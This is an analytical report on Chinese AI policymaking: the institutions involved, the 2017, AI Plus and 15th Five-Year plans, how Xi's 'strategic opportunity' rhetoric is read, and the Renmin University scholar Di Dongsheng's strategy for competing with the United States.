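# How China's Leaders and Advisers See Artificial Intelligence: National Standing, Safety Cooperation and the Limits of Outside Knowledge

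## Who makes AI policy in China, and what have they decided?

China and the United States matter most in the development of artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese government has treated AI as a national priority since July 2017, when it set a goal of leading the world in the field by 2030. Many of the scholars and officials who advise the leadership argue that AI can raise China's standing among the major powers. Other Chinese scientists, scholars and former officials warn that AI poses severe risks and want to cooperate with foreign governments, including that of the United States. Both groups address the same few leaders, in a political system where the Communist Party stands above the state and most deliberation happens in private.

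In this report, frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most mental tasks, though the usual Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean just "general-purpose AI". Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run models. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through the economy. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. People often loosely call such models open source. Chinese developers are unusually active in releasing them. In *China's AI Policies*, a 2026 draft report, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted 15 organisations in China and four in the United States that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters since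 the start of 2025.

### The order of rank

Xi Jinping leads the Party as General Secretary and heads the Politburo, whose Standing Committee is the country's highest governing body. The larger Central Committee issues the Party documents that set priorities for years at a time.

Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found little sign that Xi personally decided the rules on AI, although foreign observers often assume that he decides everything of consequence. State media had not described him as directing the rules, and the rules lacked the uncompromising quality of policies that he did run personally, such as the "zero COVID" lockdowns. On this account, Xi sets the general direction and others work out the details, but officials will not adopt anything that contradicts his stated wishes. That judgement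 is three years old and concerns regulation. Xi has since become more visible on AI strategy. He addressed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, and in July 2026 he spoke for the first time at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, as Thome (2026) notes in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*.

The Party's own body for this field is the Central Science and Technology Commission, created in a 2023 reorganisation. Its director, Ding Xuexiang, ranks sixth on the Standing Committee, according to The Wire China, and is also a vice-premier, so he links the Party's science policy with the government's. The public learned of Ding's role only in June 2024, from a state-media report on a speech. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, saw the appointment as a sign that Xi was delegating more. IGCC (2025), a University of California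 research institute, saw the commission's creation as a way to tighten control over science. Both can be right if the Party took authority from the ministries and Xi then left a deputy to exercise it day to day. Sheehan expected the commission to focus mainly on research projects and national laboratories, and much less on regulation.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the 2017 AI plan and the 2025 AI Plus programme. It also drafts the five-year plans and submits them to the legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), for approval.

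Under the cabinet the work divides by function:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning ministry, coordinates AI Plus. In March 2025 it announced a state guidance fund of 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion).
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) looks after AI in industry. At a meeting in June 2025 it ordered the use of large models in key manufacturing sectors, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*.
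- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) handles research. It housed the office that carried out the 2017 plan, and an expert committee connected to it wrote the country's early principles of AI ethics.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs presents China's position to other governments and publishes its declarations on how the world should govern AI.
- The Ministry of Commerce, which is responsible for trade, has a part in the domestic programme too. It was one of eight bodies behind CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.
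- The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission acts as shareholder in the companies that the central government owns. In February 2026 its chairman, Zhang Yuzhuo, told them to act as key providers of computing infrastructure, as reported in China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026).

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), created in 2014, is both a Party and a government body, and its main job is to control online content. It became the chief author of China's AI rules because AI first became a political problem there through news feeds and faked videos. Other ministries sign the final versions, which gives them a stake in enforcement. All these bodies compete to get higher authorities to adopt their own policies.

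### How advice reaches the leaders

The most direct way for experts to advise China's top leaders is the Politburo study session, where an expert briefs the leaders and the General Secretary then speaks. The public gets an official summary, called a readout. The Politburo held sessions on AI in October 2018 and April 2025. Because these were six and a half years apart, most advice has to reach the leaders through lower-level channels.

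Some advisers sit on formal committees. The 2017 plan created an AI Strategy Advisory Committee to study long-range questions and assess major decisions. A separate committee of governance experts, with ties to MOST, issued eight principles in 2019 and a set of ethical norms in 2021. Think tanks do more of the ongoing work. Sheehan singles out the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which answers to MIIT and has worked closely with the CAC, and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. Sheehan also names the scholars Xue Lan and Liang Zheng of Tsinghua, and the legal scholar Zhang Linghan.

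The Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference is an advisory congress that meets each March alongside the legislature. Its delegates can comment and submit proposals, but they do not vote on laws or plans. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that they received the draft of the new five-year plan for review in March 2026. The Central Committee had settled the plan's priorities the previous October, so an adviser who wanted a major change had to make the case well before the delegates met. The State Council submitted the draft on 5 March, according to LexisNexis' *China Unveils 20 Major Targets in the Draft Outline* (2026), and the legislature approved it on 12 March.

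Companies try to influence policy through industry alliances, in-house policy institutes, and direct contact with regulators. The new five-year plan includes a promise to give them a larger role in major decisions on technological innovation, though Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the plan as a whole contains many aspirations but few specifics.

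None of these people argue freely. Few will contradict the prevailing ideology, and there is less room for debate on more sensitive subjects. Sheehan found the discussion of AI rules unusually lively by Chinese standards, perhaps because the questions were technical and new and no ministry had yet spent decades defending a position on them.

### One rule, from first idea to final text

Sheehan describes AI rulemaking in China as a funnel with four layers. A change in the real world creates a problem. Xi's priorities and Party ideology determine what kind of problem it is. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over remedies, and the bureaucracies turn some of their ideas into regulatory text. Issues move back and forth between the layers. China's first major binding regulation on algorithms covered recommendation algorithms, the programs that choose what each user of an app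 sees next. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) follows that regulation back to a magazine interview.

In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told the business magazine *Caijing* that his news app Toutiao needed no editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for which news came first, but Toutiao used an algorithm to match stories to each reader. Later that month the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, replied in an editorial that editors were needed even more in an age of algorithms. In September 2017 its website ran three articles in three days against recommendation algorithms. Regulators summoned Toutiao's managers that December, and in April 2018 the CAC had app stores block downloads of the app for three weeks.

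Turning this displeasure into a rule took much longer. Early in 2019 the CAC asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which brings together companies, universities and state institutes, to set up a technical committee led by CAICT. The committee held workshops with the big platforms, drafted a self-discipline pledge for them to sign, and wrote technical requirements for news recommendation. A broad CAC regulation on online content in December 2019 briefly addressed recommendation algorithms but left the issue unresolved. A year later the Central Committee included them in a long list of legal problems to deal with by 2025. Sheehan counts this as a success for the CAC in bringing its issue to the top leadership.

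A different complaint about algorithms arose in September 2020, when the magazine *Renwu* published an investigation of food-delivery drivers who ran red lights and rode against traffic to meet times set by an algorithm. The article drew on years of fieldwork by Chinese sociologists and caused a national outcry. The CAC's draft rule, published on 27 August 2021, included protections for workers whose schedules and pay depend on algorithms. Advisers who helped draft the rule told Sheehan that the article was the reason for these protections.

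Drafting usually follows the same steps. One bureau of the CAC writes a text and circulates it to the other bureaus, then to other ministries. The public can comment on the next version, and the ministries review it again before it becomes final. A single regulation may involve more than a hundred outside experts, some of whom write parts of it. For the rule on recommendation algorithms, the competition regulator joined as a signatory at the end, and the final version included a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices, most likely at the regulator's request. Four agencies signed the rule on 31 December 2021, five years after the *People's Daily* editorial, and it took effect on 1 March 2022. It gave users the right to turn recommendations off and required companies to file details of their algorithms in a state registry.

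Companies can also shape such texts. While the CAC was preparing a companion rule on deepfakes, Tencent's research institute published a report in May 2020 that proposed the milder term "deep synthesis". State media had never used the phrase before, but it appears in the title of the 2022 regulation. Its adoption may also have hurt Tencent, because the broader term covered AI-written text and other products that "deepfake" would not have.

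The core of both rules came from the Party's concern with information. Outsiders added provisions or changed the vocabulary, but in Sheehan's account none of them persuaded the Party to give up its original aim. The account relies partly on conversations with advisers, who may overstate their own influence. It also concerns online content, where the regulator lacked technical staff and needed help. Advisers on military or foreign policy may well have less influence than the sociologists did.

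### The three plans

The State Council published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017 (in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation*, 2017). In it, the council admits that China trailed the developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan has three steps, each with a date.

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
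| 2020 | Keep in step with the advanced level worldwide | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The plan is formally a cabinet notice to the rest of the government. It assigned officials tasks, including annual assessments of progress, but set no production quotas for companies, and one of its principles was that firms should choose their own technical routes. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) observed in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that the Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the state set targets. Local governments responded quickly to the plan. Shanghai published its own version in October 2017, three months after the national one.

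The second document sets out the programme most people call AI Plus, which is more about spreading the use of AI than inventing new technology. The State Council dated the document 21 August 2025 and released it five days later, and CSET's translation is titled *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The programme covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. By 2027 AI should be broadly integrated with all six, and the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) should exceed 70%. The rate should pass 90% by 2030, and by 2035 China should have fully entered an "intelligent economy" and "smart society". The text does not define the penetration rate, so officials will have some latitude in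 deciding whether they have met the targets.

"Opinions" here are instructions from a higher office to lower ones. The State Council addressed these to every provincial government and ministry, told them to adapt the programme to local conditions, and attached no penalties. The Opinions take practical effect through later documents for individual sectors. The NDRC and the energy administration wrote one for energy, and the Ministry of Education issued its plan for schools and universities in 2026. The manufacturing document is more concrete than the Opinions. In CSET's translation, the eight bodies that issued it plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

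The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, ranks highest of the three. It covers the whole economy and society, and AI has a far larger place in it than in the previous plan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. Word counts are a poor guide to spending, but the plan's contents also reflect AI's larger role. The plan incorporates AI Plus and adds national computing clusters, government purchases of computing services, cheaper compute for small firms, and shared datasets for training. It also briefly mentions exploring paths towards 通用人工智能, a phrase analysts interpret differently. For the digital economy as a whole, the plan aims for core industries to reach 12.5% of GDP.

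On the day the NPC approved the five-year plan, it also passed a National Development Planning Law, which gives the system of five-year plans its own statute for the first time, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). Jernite and colleagues summarise the law as requiring ministries and local governments to draw up working arrangements that follow the plan, fiscal and industrial policy to be consistent with it, and central funds to go first to its major projects. Changes to the plan need the NPC's approval. Enforcement looks weaker. In its *Two Sessions* commentary, the consultancy China Policy judges that the provisions on accountability for unauthorised changes are too vague to have much force until further regulations arrive. Paul Triolo, writing in the DigiChina forum, goes further and calls the five-year plans high-level guidance that stopped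 being plans in the old sense long ago.

For companies, the pressure is mostly financial. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management says in the same forum that the Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and that subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half at some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. The developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the plan was final, because public contracts in effect required it. Local officials have responded even more eagerly. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China recalls that they raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without regard to demand or grid capacity. The new plan therefore includes an instruction to build computing infrastructure in an "orderly" way.

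## What do Chinese leaders mean when they call AI a strategic opportunity?

The three plans set targets and assign work, but the best public evidence of the reasons behind them is what Xi and his colleagues have told officials and foreign audiences since 2018. The leadership uses "strategic opportunity" for a period or a technology that can improve China's position relative to other powers. The Party applies the phrase mostly to periods. In October 2020 the Central Committee declared that China was "still in an important period of strategic opportunity". *丢掉旧观念 跟上新时代* (Ran, 2021), a newspaper column urging officials to keep up with the times, quotes this line. The Party treats AI as one of the developments that make the period an opportunity.

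### The leaders' words, 2018 to 2026

Xi made the case most fully on 31 October 2018, at the first Politburo study session on AI, where the computer scientist Gao Wen gave the lecture. According to the readout in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), Xi called AI a strategic technology with a "lead goose" effect, meaning that it pulls other industries along. He said China's ability to seize the opportunities of a new technological and industrial revolution depended on developing AI faster. He described AI as a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition, and as a resource for "leapfrog development", in which a country skips stages that others went through. He also said AI was already affecting the structure of international politics and economics.

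By the second session, on 25 April 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled the leading American ones. Xi claimed a "systematic leap" in China's AI strength but told the Politburo to face the remaining gaps. His most quoted phrase from that day is 占领先机、赢得优势, which the Jamestown Foundation translates as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" and CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) translates as "seize this critical moment and win superiority". The first noun, 先机, suggests a chance that goes to whoever moves early, and the second, 优势, can mean anything from an edge to outright superiority, so how ambitious Xi sounds in English depends partly on the translator.

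The rest of Xi's sentence gets less attention. He said that to win this advantage, China needed breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools, and he went on to discuss chips and foundational software. He was arguing for work on China's weak points, and he assumed his listeners wanted the advantage.

Xi reportedly used an even stronger phrase on 20 January 2026, when he addressed ministers and provincial leaders at the Central Party School. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI ‘epoch-making’ as China’s focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026), relaying a report in the *South China Morning Post*, says he called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation" and compared it to the Industrial Revolution and the early internet. Neither the phrase nor the comparison appears in the speech as the Party journal *Qiushi* printed it on 30 April, under the title *在省部级主要领导干部学习贯彻党的二十届四中全会精神专题研讨班上的讲话*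 (2026). Editors may have cut them, or the newspaper may have had another source. Until someone produces a Chinese original, "epoch-making" is weak evidence of what Xi thinks.

In the printed version, Xi told the ministers that China was in a period when strategic opportunities coexist with risks and challenges, and unpredictable factors are increasing. His first example of changing conditions was the technological revolution "represented by artificial intelligence", which was creating new ways to produce, live, learn and work, along with some hidden dangers. His second was China's shrinking population. The evening news summary, translated in CCTV's *Xi Jinping Delivered an Important Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2026), mentioned the technological revolution at this point but not AI. Trivium China's *Xi wants top officials focused on manufacturing* (2026) interprets the speech as mainly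 about factories, and the full text supports that reading better than it supports the "epoch-making" headline.

Xi did make the historical comparison on the record in July 2026, in his keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In the official English version, Xi's *Full text* (2026), he named the steam engine, electricity and the internet as inventions that had each reshaped work and life, and said that "major changes unseen in a century" were now accelerating. He called AI a "rare, historic opportunity". The opportunity described in 2018 was China's, but in Shanghai he spoke of one shared by all countries, and urged them to use it by sharing technology and encouraging open source. A host inviting foreign governments to cooperate is unlikely to tell them that he hopes to get ahead of them, so on the question of national rank, the domestic speeches are better evidence than the keynote.

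Chinese leaders' basic description of AI has barely changed in eight years. In October 2026 Ding Xuexiang told a Tsinghua University advisory board chaired by Tim Cook that AI was a key force driving a new round of technological revolution and industrial transformation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026). Xi told the Politburo almost exactly the same thing in 2018.

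### The theory of history behind the words

The speeches rest on an argument about how countries rise and fall. No single speech contains all of it, but its steps are fairly easy to reconstruct.

1. **Technological revolutions change the ranking of states.** In a 2019 white paper, the Chinese government wrote that Western powers had dominated international politics and the world economy since the First Industrial Revolution. The political scientist Doshi (2021), in *Great Changes Unseen in a Century*, an excerpt from his book on Chinese strategy, quotes this passage among many others.
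2. **China missed the earlier revolutions.** Xi's list in Shanghai left out who had gained from steam power. Britain had, and it went on to defeat the Qing empire in the Opium Wars. In 1872 the Qing general Li Hongzhang lamented "great changes unseen in 3,000 years", the phrase that Xi has adapted. A commentary by Xinhua in 2017 dated China's period of "hurt and shame" from those wars and predicted a return to the top of the world by 2050.
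3. **The present revolution comes while power is already shifting.** Xi introduced "great changes unseen in a century" in December 2017, in a speech to China's ambassadors. He made the link to technology in October 2020, when he called innovation a "key variable" in those changes, as reported in Xinhua's *习近平:深刻认识推进量子科技发展重大意义* (2020).
4. **Countries that move early keep their advantage.** Yang (2024), in *习近平关于人工智能重要论述的形成逻辑、核心要义及实践方略*, a study by a professor of Marxism at Shanghai University, groups part of Xi's thinking on AI under a "strategic opportunity view" and urges China to build a first-mover advantage. An essay on Laoyaoba, a Chinese technology site, goes further: whoever takes the lead in AI will have more say on the international stage.

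The fourth step is the weakest. Xi's own word "leapfrog" implies that latecomers can overtake, as China has in electric cars. The Strategist's *China's plan to scale its way to AI dominance* (2026), a commentary from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that China leads the world in making and exporting them, although its industry once had a reputation for lagging behind Western competitors in technology. Overtaking is compatible with a lasting early lead if each revolution lets countries change rank only for a short time. Xi seemed to have something like this in mind in 2018, when he told a BRICS business forum that the coming decade would speed up changes in the balance of power. But he has not explained why an early lead in AI should last when Chinese companies themselves publish strong models for anyone to copy.

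### Does the phrase mean displacing the United States?

Doshi thinks Chinese strategy changes when Beijing's estimate of American power changes. The collapse of the Soviet Union left China facing a much stronger United States, so Deng Xiaoping told officials to hide their capabilities and bide their time. After the 2008 financial crisis, Hu Jintao called for "actively accomplishing something". In Doshi's view, the phrase "great changes unseen in a century" marks a third, global phase, which aims to displace the United States as the leading state by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Doshi made this argument in a book he wrote before joining the Biden administration's National Security Council as a director for China.

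Doshi's evidence comes from Chinese texts. An early use of the phrase is in a 2009 essay on the financial crisis and American economic hegemony by Yuan Peng, who led the United States institute at a think tank under the Ministry of State Security. The phrase then almost disappeared until the senior diplomat Yang Jiechi revived it in a January 2017 essay, a week before Donald Trump first took office. The next month Xi spoke of profound changes in the "international balance of forces", which Doshi regards as a euphemism for American decline. Xi used the phrase itself that December. Doshi also draws on Xi's report to the 2017 Party Congress, his speech to a 2018 conference on foreign affairs, and the 2019 white paper, which called China's rise the greatest of the changes.

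Doshi relies more on scholars and Party theorists to explain what the phrase means. Zhang Yunling, who has at times advised the Foreign Ministry, expected China to surpass the United States in overall strength in the first half of this century. Ren Jingjing of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences suggested that China's economy might be well ahead of America's by 2030, its high-tech research spending larger by 2035, and its military spending larger by 2050.

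The texts show fairly clearly that influential Chinese figures saw the shift in relative power as an opening. They are weaker evidence that the leadership has a plan to displace the United States. Doshi concedes that Xi's own language was often oblique, and most of the explicit statements come from other people. A forecast that China's economy will be larger than America's is also quite different from an instruction to take over America's role. Doshi replies that such views are common enough to count as a consensus and resemble what Party elites believe. This is somewhat persuasive for writers at the Central Party School, whose job includes standardising Party concepts, but less so for the thousands of academic papers he mentions, because Chinese academics write about whatever phrase the leader has just adopted.

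Some of the texts also allow a milder reading. In the white paper, the government wrote that no country or bloc could now dominate world affairs alone, which could express a wish for several strong powers. In the essay that Doshi quotes on the redistribution of power, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University also warned that triumphant talk about the "great changes" would alarm Western countries and lead to stronger containment.

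The material is also dated, ending in January 2021, when Xi told officials that "time and momentum are on our side". In 2019, a Central Party School dean argued that the opportunities deserved more attention than the risks. The formula Xi used in January 2026 mentions opportunities and risks together.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, Liu and Tan (2026) from Wuhan University argue instead that China's AI policy is less a bid for global dominance than "inward-looking self-actualization". They say an old ideal of rule by sage-kings leads the public to accept a strong state that promises a better order, and that technology is now the means of achieving that order. Liu and Tan do not examine Doshi's texts, and their claim about civilisational tradition is much harder to test than one about dated speeches. Their account also does not easily explain why Xi spoke plainly of global competition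 in 2018. For AI, the safest conclusion from the leaders' own words is that they want China to rank higher and depend less on the United States. Doshi infers that they also want to take America's place, but the speeches on AI add little evidence for this.

### Which words support which goal?

"Strategic opportunity" covers at least five goals, and the public wording supports some of them much better than others.

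| Goal | Xi's words | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | A "leap ahead in productivity" (2018) | Explicit |
| Self-reliance | Core technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands" (2018) | Explicit |
| A say in global rules | "The initiative in AI development and governance" (2025) | Explicit, but in the language of cooperation |
| Domestic legitimacy | AI to create "a beautiful life for the people" (2018) | Mostly inference |
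| Military strength | "National security" (2018) | Inference |

Growth appears in all the speeches. It was also the theme of a State Council study session on AI that Premier Li Qiang led in February 2026, where he called for a push in innovation, industry and applications (China Daily, 2026). In March the head of the planning ministry, Zheng Shanjie, said that AI-related industries should exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, the same figure the 2017 plan gave for related industries in that year. In July Xi said the core industries of the "smart economy" had already reached 1 trillion yuan or more. If that category matches the "core AI industry" of the 2017 plan, China has reached the 2030 target four years early, but officials may have widened the definition.

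China's goal of self-reliance in AI is older than the American export controls that many foreign analysts use to explain it. Xi told the Politburo to keep core AI technologies in Chinese hands four years before Washington restricted the sale of advanced chips in October 2022. The controls did make the problem urgent, and Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's forum on the April 2025 session, read Xi's call for an independent system of chips and software as a direct response to them. But because the goal came first, lifting the controls would probably not end the policy. Chinese leaders also treat self-reliance as compatible with open international cooperation, and Ding called for both in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026).

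Xi asked the Politburo in 2025 to seek early agreement on global AI frameworks and standards, and to help poorer countries build their own capabilities. He did not say that China should write the rules. The essay on Laoyaoba links a lead in AI to setting rules more directly, treating it as a source of "discourse power" (话语权), the ability to set the terms on which others talk and act.

Neither Politburo readout mentions the armed forces. Outsiders infer a military goal from other documents or from general reasoning about power. Bishop (2018), who writes the newsletter *Sinocism*, concluded on the day of the first session that the Party saw AI as the main technological battleground of the future, whose winner would gain economic, social and military advantages. That is a reasonable guess, since Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, but he did not say it in the published summary.

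Analysts also infer that China's leaders see AI as a way to strengthen the Party's legitimacy. In 2018 Xi listed education, health care, housing, transport and care for the elderly as fields where AI should improve people's lives, and in the same passage he called for its use in public security. The Jamestown Foundation argues that using AI across the economy supports the Party's political legitimacy. Commentators in The Strategist add that the official formula "safe, reliable and controllable" links the technology to political stability. Xi's list alone is weak evidence of this motive, since any government would promise better hospitals. The motive is plausible mainly because the Party bases so much of its claim to rule on rising living standards.

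### Ritual or instruction?

A sceptic could reply that this reads too much into stock phrases, since Xi has used nearly the same words for other technologies. In 2020 he urged the Politburo to make the first move in quantum technology. In January 2026 he said "industries of the future" would help China gain a competitive edge and seize the initiative, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges breakthroughs in development of industries of the future* (2026). Helen Toner of CSET, writing in the DigiChina forum, was struck by how closely the 2025 readout on AI resembled earlier messaging. It didn't mention large language models or agents, although these had transformed the field since 2018, and the invited expert, Zheng Nanning, specialised in computer vision.

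The way such speeches circulate also looks like ritual. In May 2025 the Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) issued a monthly study guide for all staff and students. It listed twelve compulsory items, with the April AI session third and remarks Xi had made while planting trees seventh.

MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by a Berlin institute that studies China, reports that 9% of all Party and state documents in 2024 mentioned AI, and that the share had risen consistently since 2015. MERICS searched for the term 人工智能, but the overview does not explain which collection of documents it searched, how many there were, or which levels of government they came from. A passing mention counts as much as a national plan. If a hundred cities copy a phrase from Beijing, the count rises by a hundred, whether or not any of them acts on it. The figure shows that the subject has spread through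 official documents, but not whether officials mention AI out of enthusiasm, obedience or worry about risks. It also predates the State Council's AI Plus document of August 2025.

Top leaders can issue many documents but have little time, so the topics they choose to study are a sign of their priorities. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026) calculates that about a quarter of the current Politburo's study sessions have been on technology, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023. Most of those sessions were not about AI, but the increase is hard to explain as habit.

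Even a ritual phrase can influence what officials do. DigiChina's introduction to the 2018 readout cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who listed several uses of study sessions besides educating the leaders, including building consensus at the top and sending signals to lower officials. If the signals work, a change in wording should come before a change in what officials do. At the April 2025 session, Xi put new stress on applications. The industry ministry's June order on large models came out of a meeting to study his latest instructions, and the AI Plus document followed in August. This sequence fits, but the government had already announced "AI+" in March 2024, so the session raised the priority of an existing policy rather than starting a new one.

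Public spending has followed the same priorities. According to MERICS, several local governments issue vouchers for computing power worth 1 to 10 million yuan a year to a single organisation, which typically cover 10 to 30% of a purchase. A state venture fund for AI began in January 2025 with 60 billion yuan. The fund predates the General Secretary's speech at that year's Politburo session, so the speech cannot have caused it, but officials who want to spend on AI can now cite him in support.

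Xi's complaints are the most persuasive evidence that officials respond to his slogans, since he would not need to restrain officials who ignored them. In the January 2026 speech to ministers, he warned them not to rush into new industries just because others were doing so. He criticised local plans in which each level of government raises the targets set by the level above, and he wanted changes to the evaluation of officials to stop a cycle in which "figures produce officials and officials produce figures". Ten days later, in the Politburo speech that *Qiushi* published as Xi's *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (2026), he asked for measures to keep local governments from launching fashionable projects and burning money. He was talking about new industries in general, but the idle data centres that Tom's Hardware describes are an example from AI.

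The complaints also show how crude the steering is. Local officials learn that a field is in favour and that visible projects may help their careers, but they may never hear the reasoning about technological revolutions and national rank. Liu and Tan cite the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, who argues that the central government presents AI as a matter of national security partly to mobilise local governments, companies and intellectuals. Zeng thinks this could backfire by pushing the industry towards an inward-looking techno-nationalism. If Zeng is right, some of the language of global competition is meant to motivate Chinese officials and companies, and foreign readers who take all of it as foreign policy will overestimate how much it reveals about Beijing's aims abroad.

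## How do Chinese scholars argue that AI will raise China's standing, and who disagrees?

Chinese scholars can be much blunter than Xi about rivalry with the United States, because those who publish in Chinese journals write mostly for Chinese readers, while Xi has to consider foreign governments. In 2025 and 2026 several scholars published plans for beating, matching or outlasting the Americans in AI. Over the same period Chinese economists and engineers, some of them with official posts, doubted that AI would deliver what its promoters promised. Most of this writing reaches foreigners through translators, who tend to pick striking pieces, so the translations show the range of opinion better than they show which opinions are common.

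### Di Dongsheng's plan for winning

Di Dongsheng is a political economist and deputy dean of the School of International Studies at Renmin University in Beijing. In September 2025, he explained in *China's AI Strategy* how he thought China could win the AI competition. He judged that the United States was then slightly ahead of China, with everyone else far behind.

Di compares American developers to Daoists seeking immortality. He says the developers expect general-purpose language models to reach a "singularity", a sudden moment of enlightenment after which the models would match or surpass the best experts in every field and keep improving themselves faster and faster. Chinese companies, he says, take the "AI plus" path, building tools for mines, ports, hospitals and building sites. In his account, they earn their money from customers, while American firms depend on telling investors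 a good story. His main example is MegaRobo Technologies, a company he had visited, which automates laboratories for drug and chip makers, but a visit to one company is weak evidence about a whole country's industry.

Di admits that DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies also pursue general-purpose AI. But he says they differ from American companies, which keep their models closed, because Chinese companies "uniformly" publish theirs. Di exaggerates slightly; *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, finds that most Chinese labs do so. He argues that free models stop American firms from gaining a monopoly and win other countries and their developers over to China's side. He likens this to "encircling the cities from the countryside", Mao Zedong's civil-war strategy of building strength in the periphery before attacking the centre.

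He then divides the contest into computing power, algorithms and data. He says American sanctions pushed China to build its own chip supply chain. He expects China to go on the offensive in chips within five years, while slow growth in electricity generation holds the Americans back. On algorithms, he claims that Chinese people have an innate ethnic talent for mathematics, but his only evidence is photographs of mathematics Olympiad winners and AI research teams. He worries, more reasonably, that higher American pay will draw the best researchers away.

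Di thinks data and cash flow will probably settle the matter. More than six billion people live outside China and the United States, and the country whose AI takes in their data and earns money from them will improve faster. He therefore wants China to use "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to get as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, from self-driving cars to surgical and even military systems. He writes that China should grab these markets early, at a loss if necessary.

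Di also expected the American approach to run out of money. He was a graduate student during the dot-com boom, and 2025 reminded him of 1999. He saw little prospect of profit at most well-known AI companies apart from Nvidia, and he thought that Nvidia and its largest customers were propping up one another's orders and valuations. In his view, AI might approach the singularity forever without reaching it, and the bubble would burst once investors understood this. He predicted "hysteria" and then a crash between 2026 and 2030, and advised investors to move into gold, silver and yuan.

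No such crash had happened by early December 2026, though the forecast covers another four years. One of Di's supporting points, that some firms had found programming with AI less efficient than programming by hand, is out of date for the models of late 2026. His chip forecast has held up better. In May 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that Beijing had kept out Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips, and that DeepSeek had announced a move to Huawei's chips in April. But China is still far behind the United States in total AI computing capacity. In Caixin's *The U.S.-China AI Competition Has Entered Deep Waters* (2026), Luo Zhiheng, chief economist at the brokerage Yuekai Securities, put the American share of the world's capacity at 75% and China's at 15%.

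Luo also sees financial danger in both countries, from an investment bubble in the United States and wasteful duplicate building by the state in China. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS similarly writes in her introduction to the translation of Di's essay that China may have its own AI bubble, although its economy is designed to tolerate inefficiency and falling profits.

Di is much more pessimistic about employment than about China's chances of winning the AI competition. He thinks AI will destroy jobs without creating many new ones, because robots will build and repair other robots, whereas cars created more jobs for drivers than carriages had for coachmen. He argues that AI mainly replaces arts graduates in the United States but will do more damage to scientists and engineers in China, so the common advice to study engineering may be wrong. In his account, employment becomes a privilege, and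 humanity splits into people who control AI and people controlled by it. Marx expected abundance to bring distribution according to need, but Di expects "distribution according to disruption" (按闹分配), in which the groups that most frighten the rulers get the largest subsidies. Competition between the great powers may then depend on whose institutions adapt fastest, and he does not claim that China's will.

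### What his contacts do and do not prove

The newsletter *Sinification*, which published the translation, lists Di's frequent exchanges with officials at the NDRC, the Foreign Ministry, MIIT and the Party's International Liaison Department, which handles relations with foreign political parties. These contacts suggest that officials consider him worth talking to, but they do not show what officials asked him, whether they agreed with him, or whether he changed any document. The dates suggest that some of the influence ran from the government to Di. The State Council published its AI Plus document in August 2025, and Di praised the "AI plus" path in September, so on that subject he was defending a decision the government had already made.

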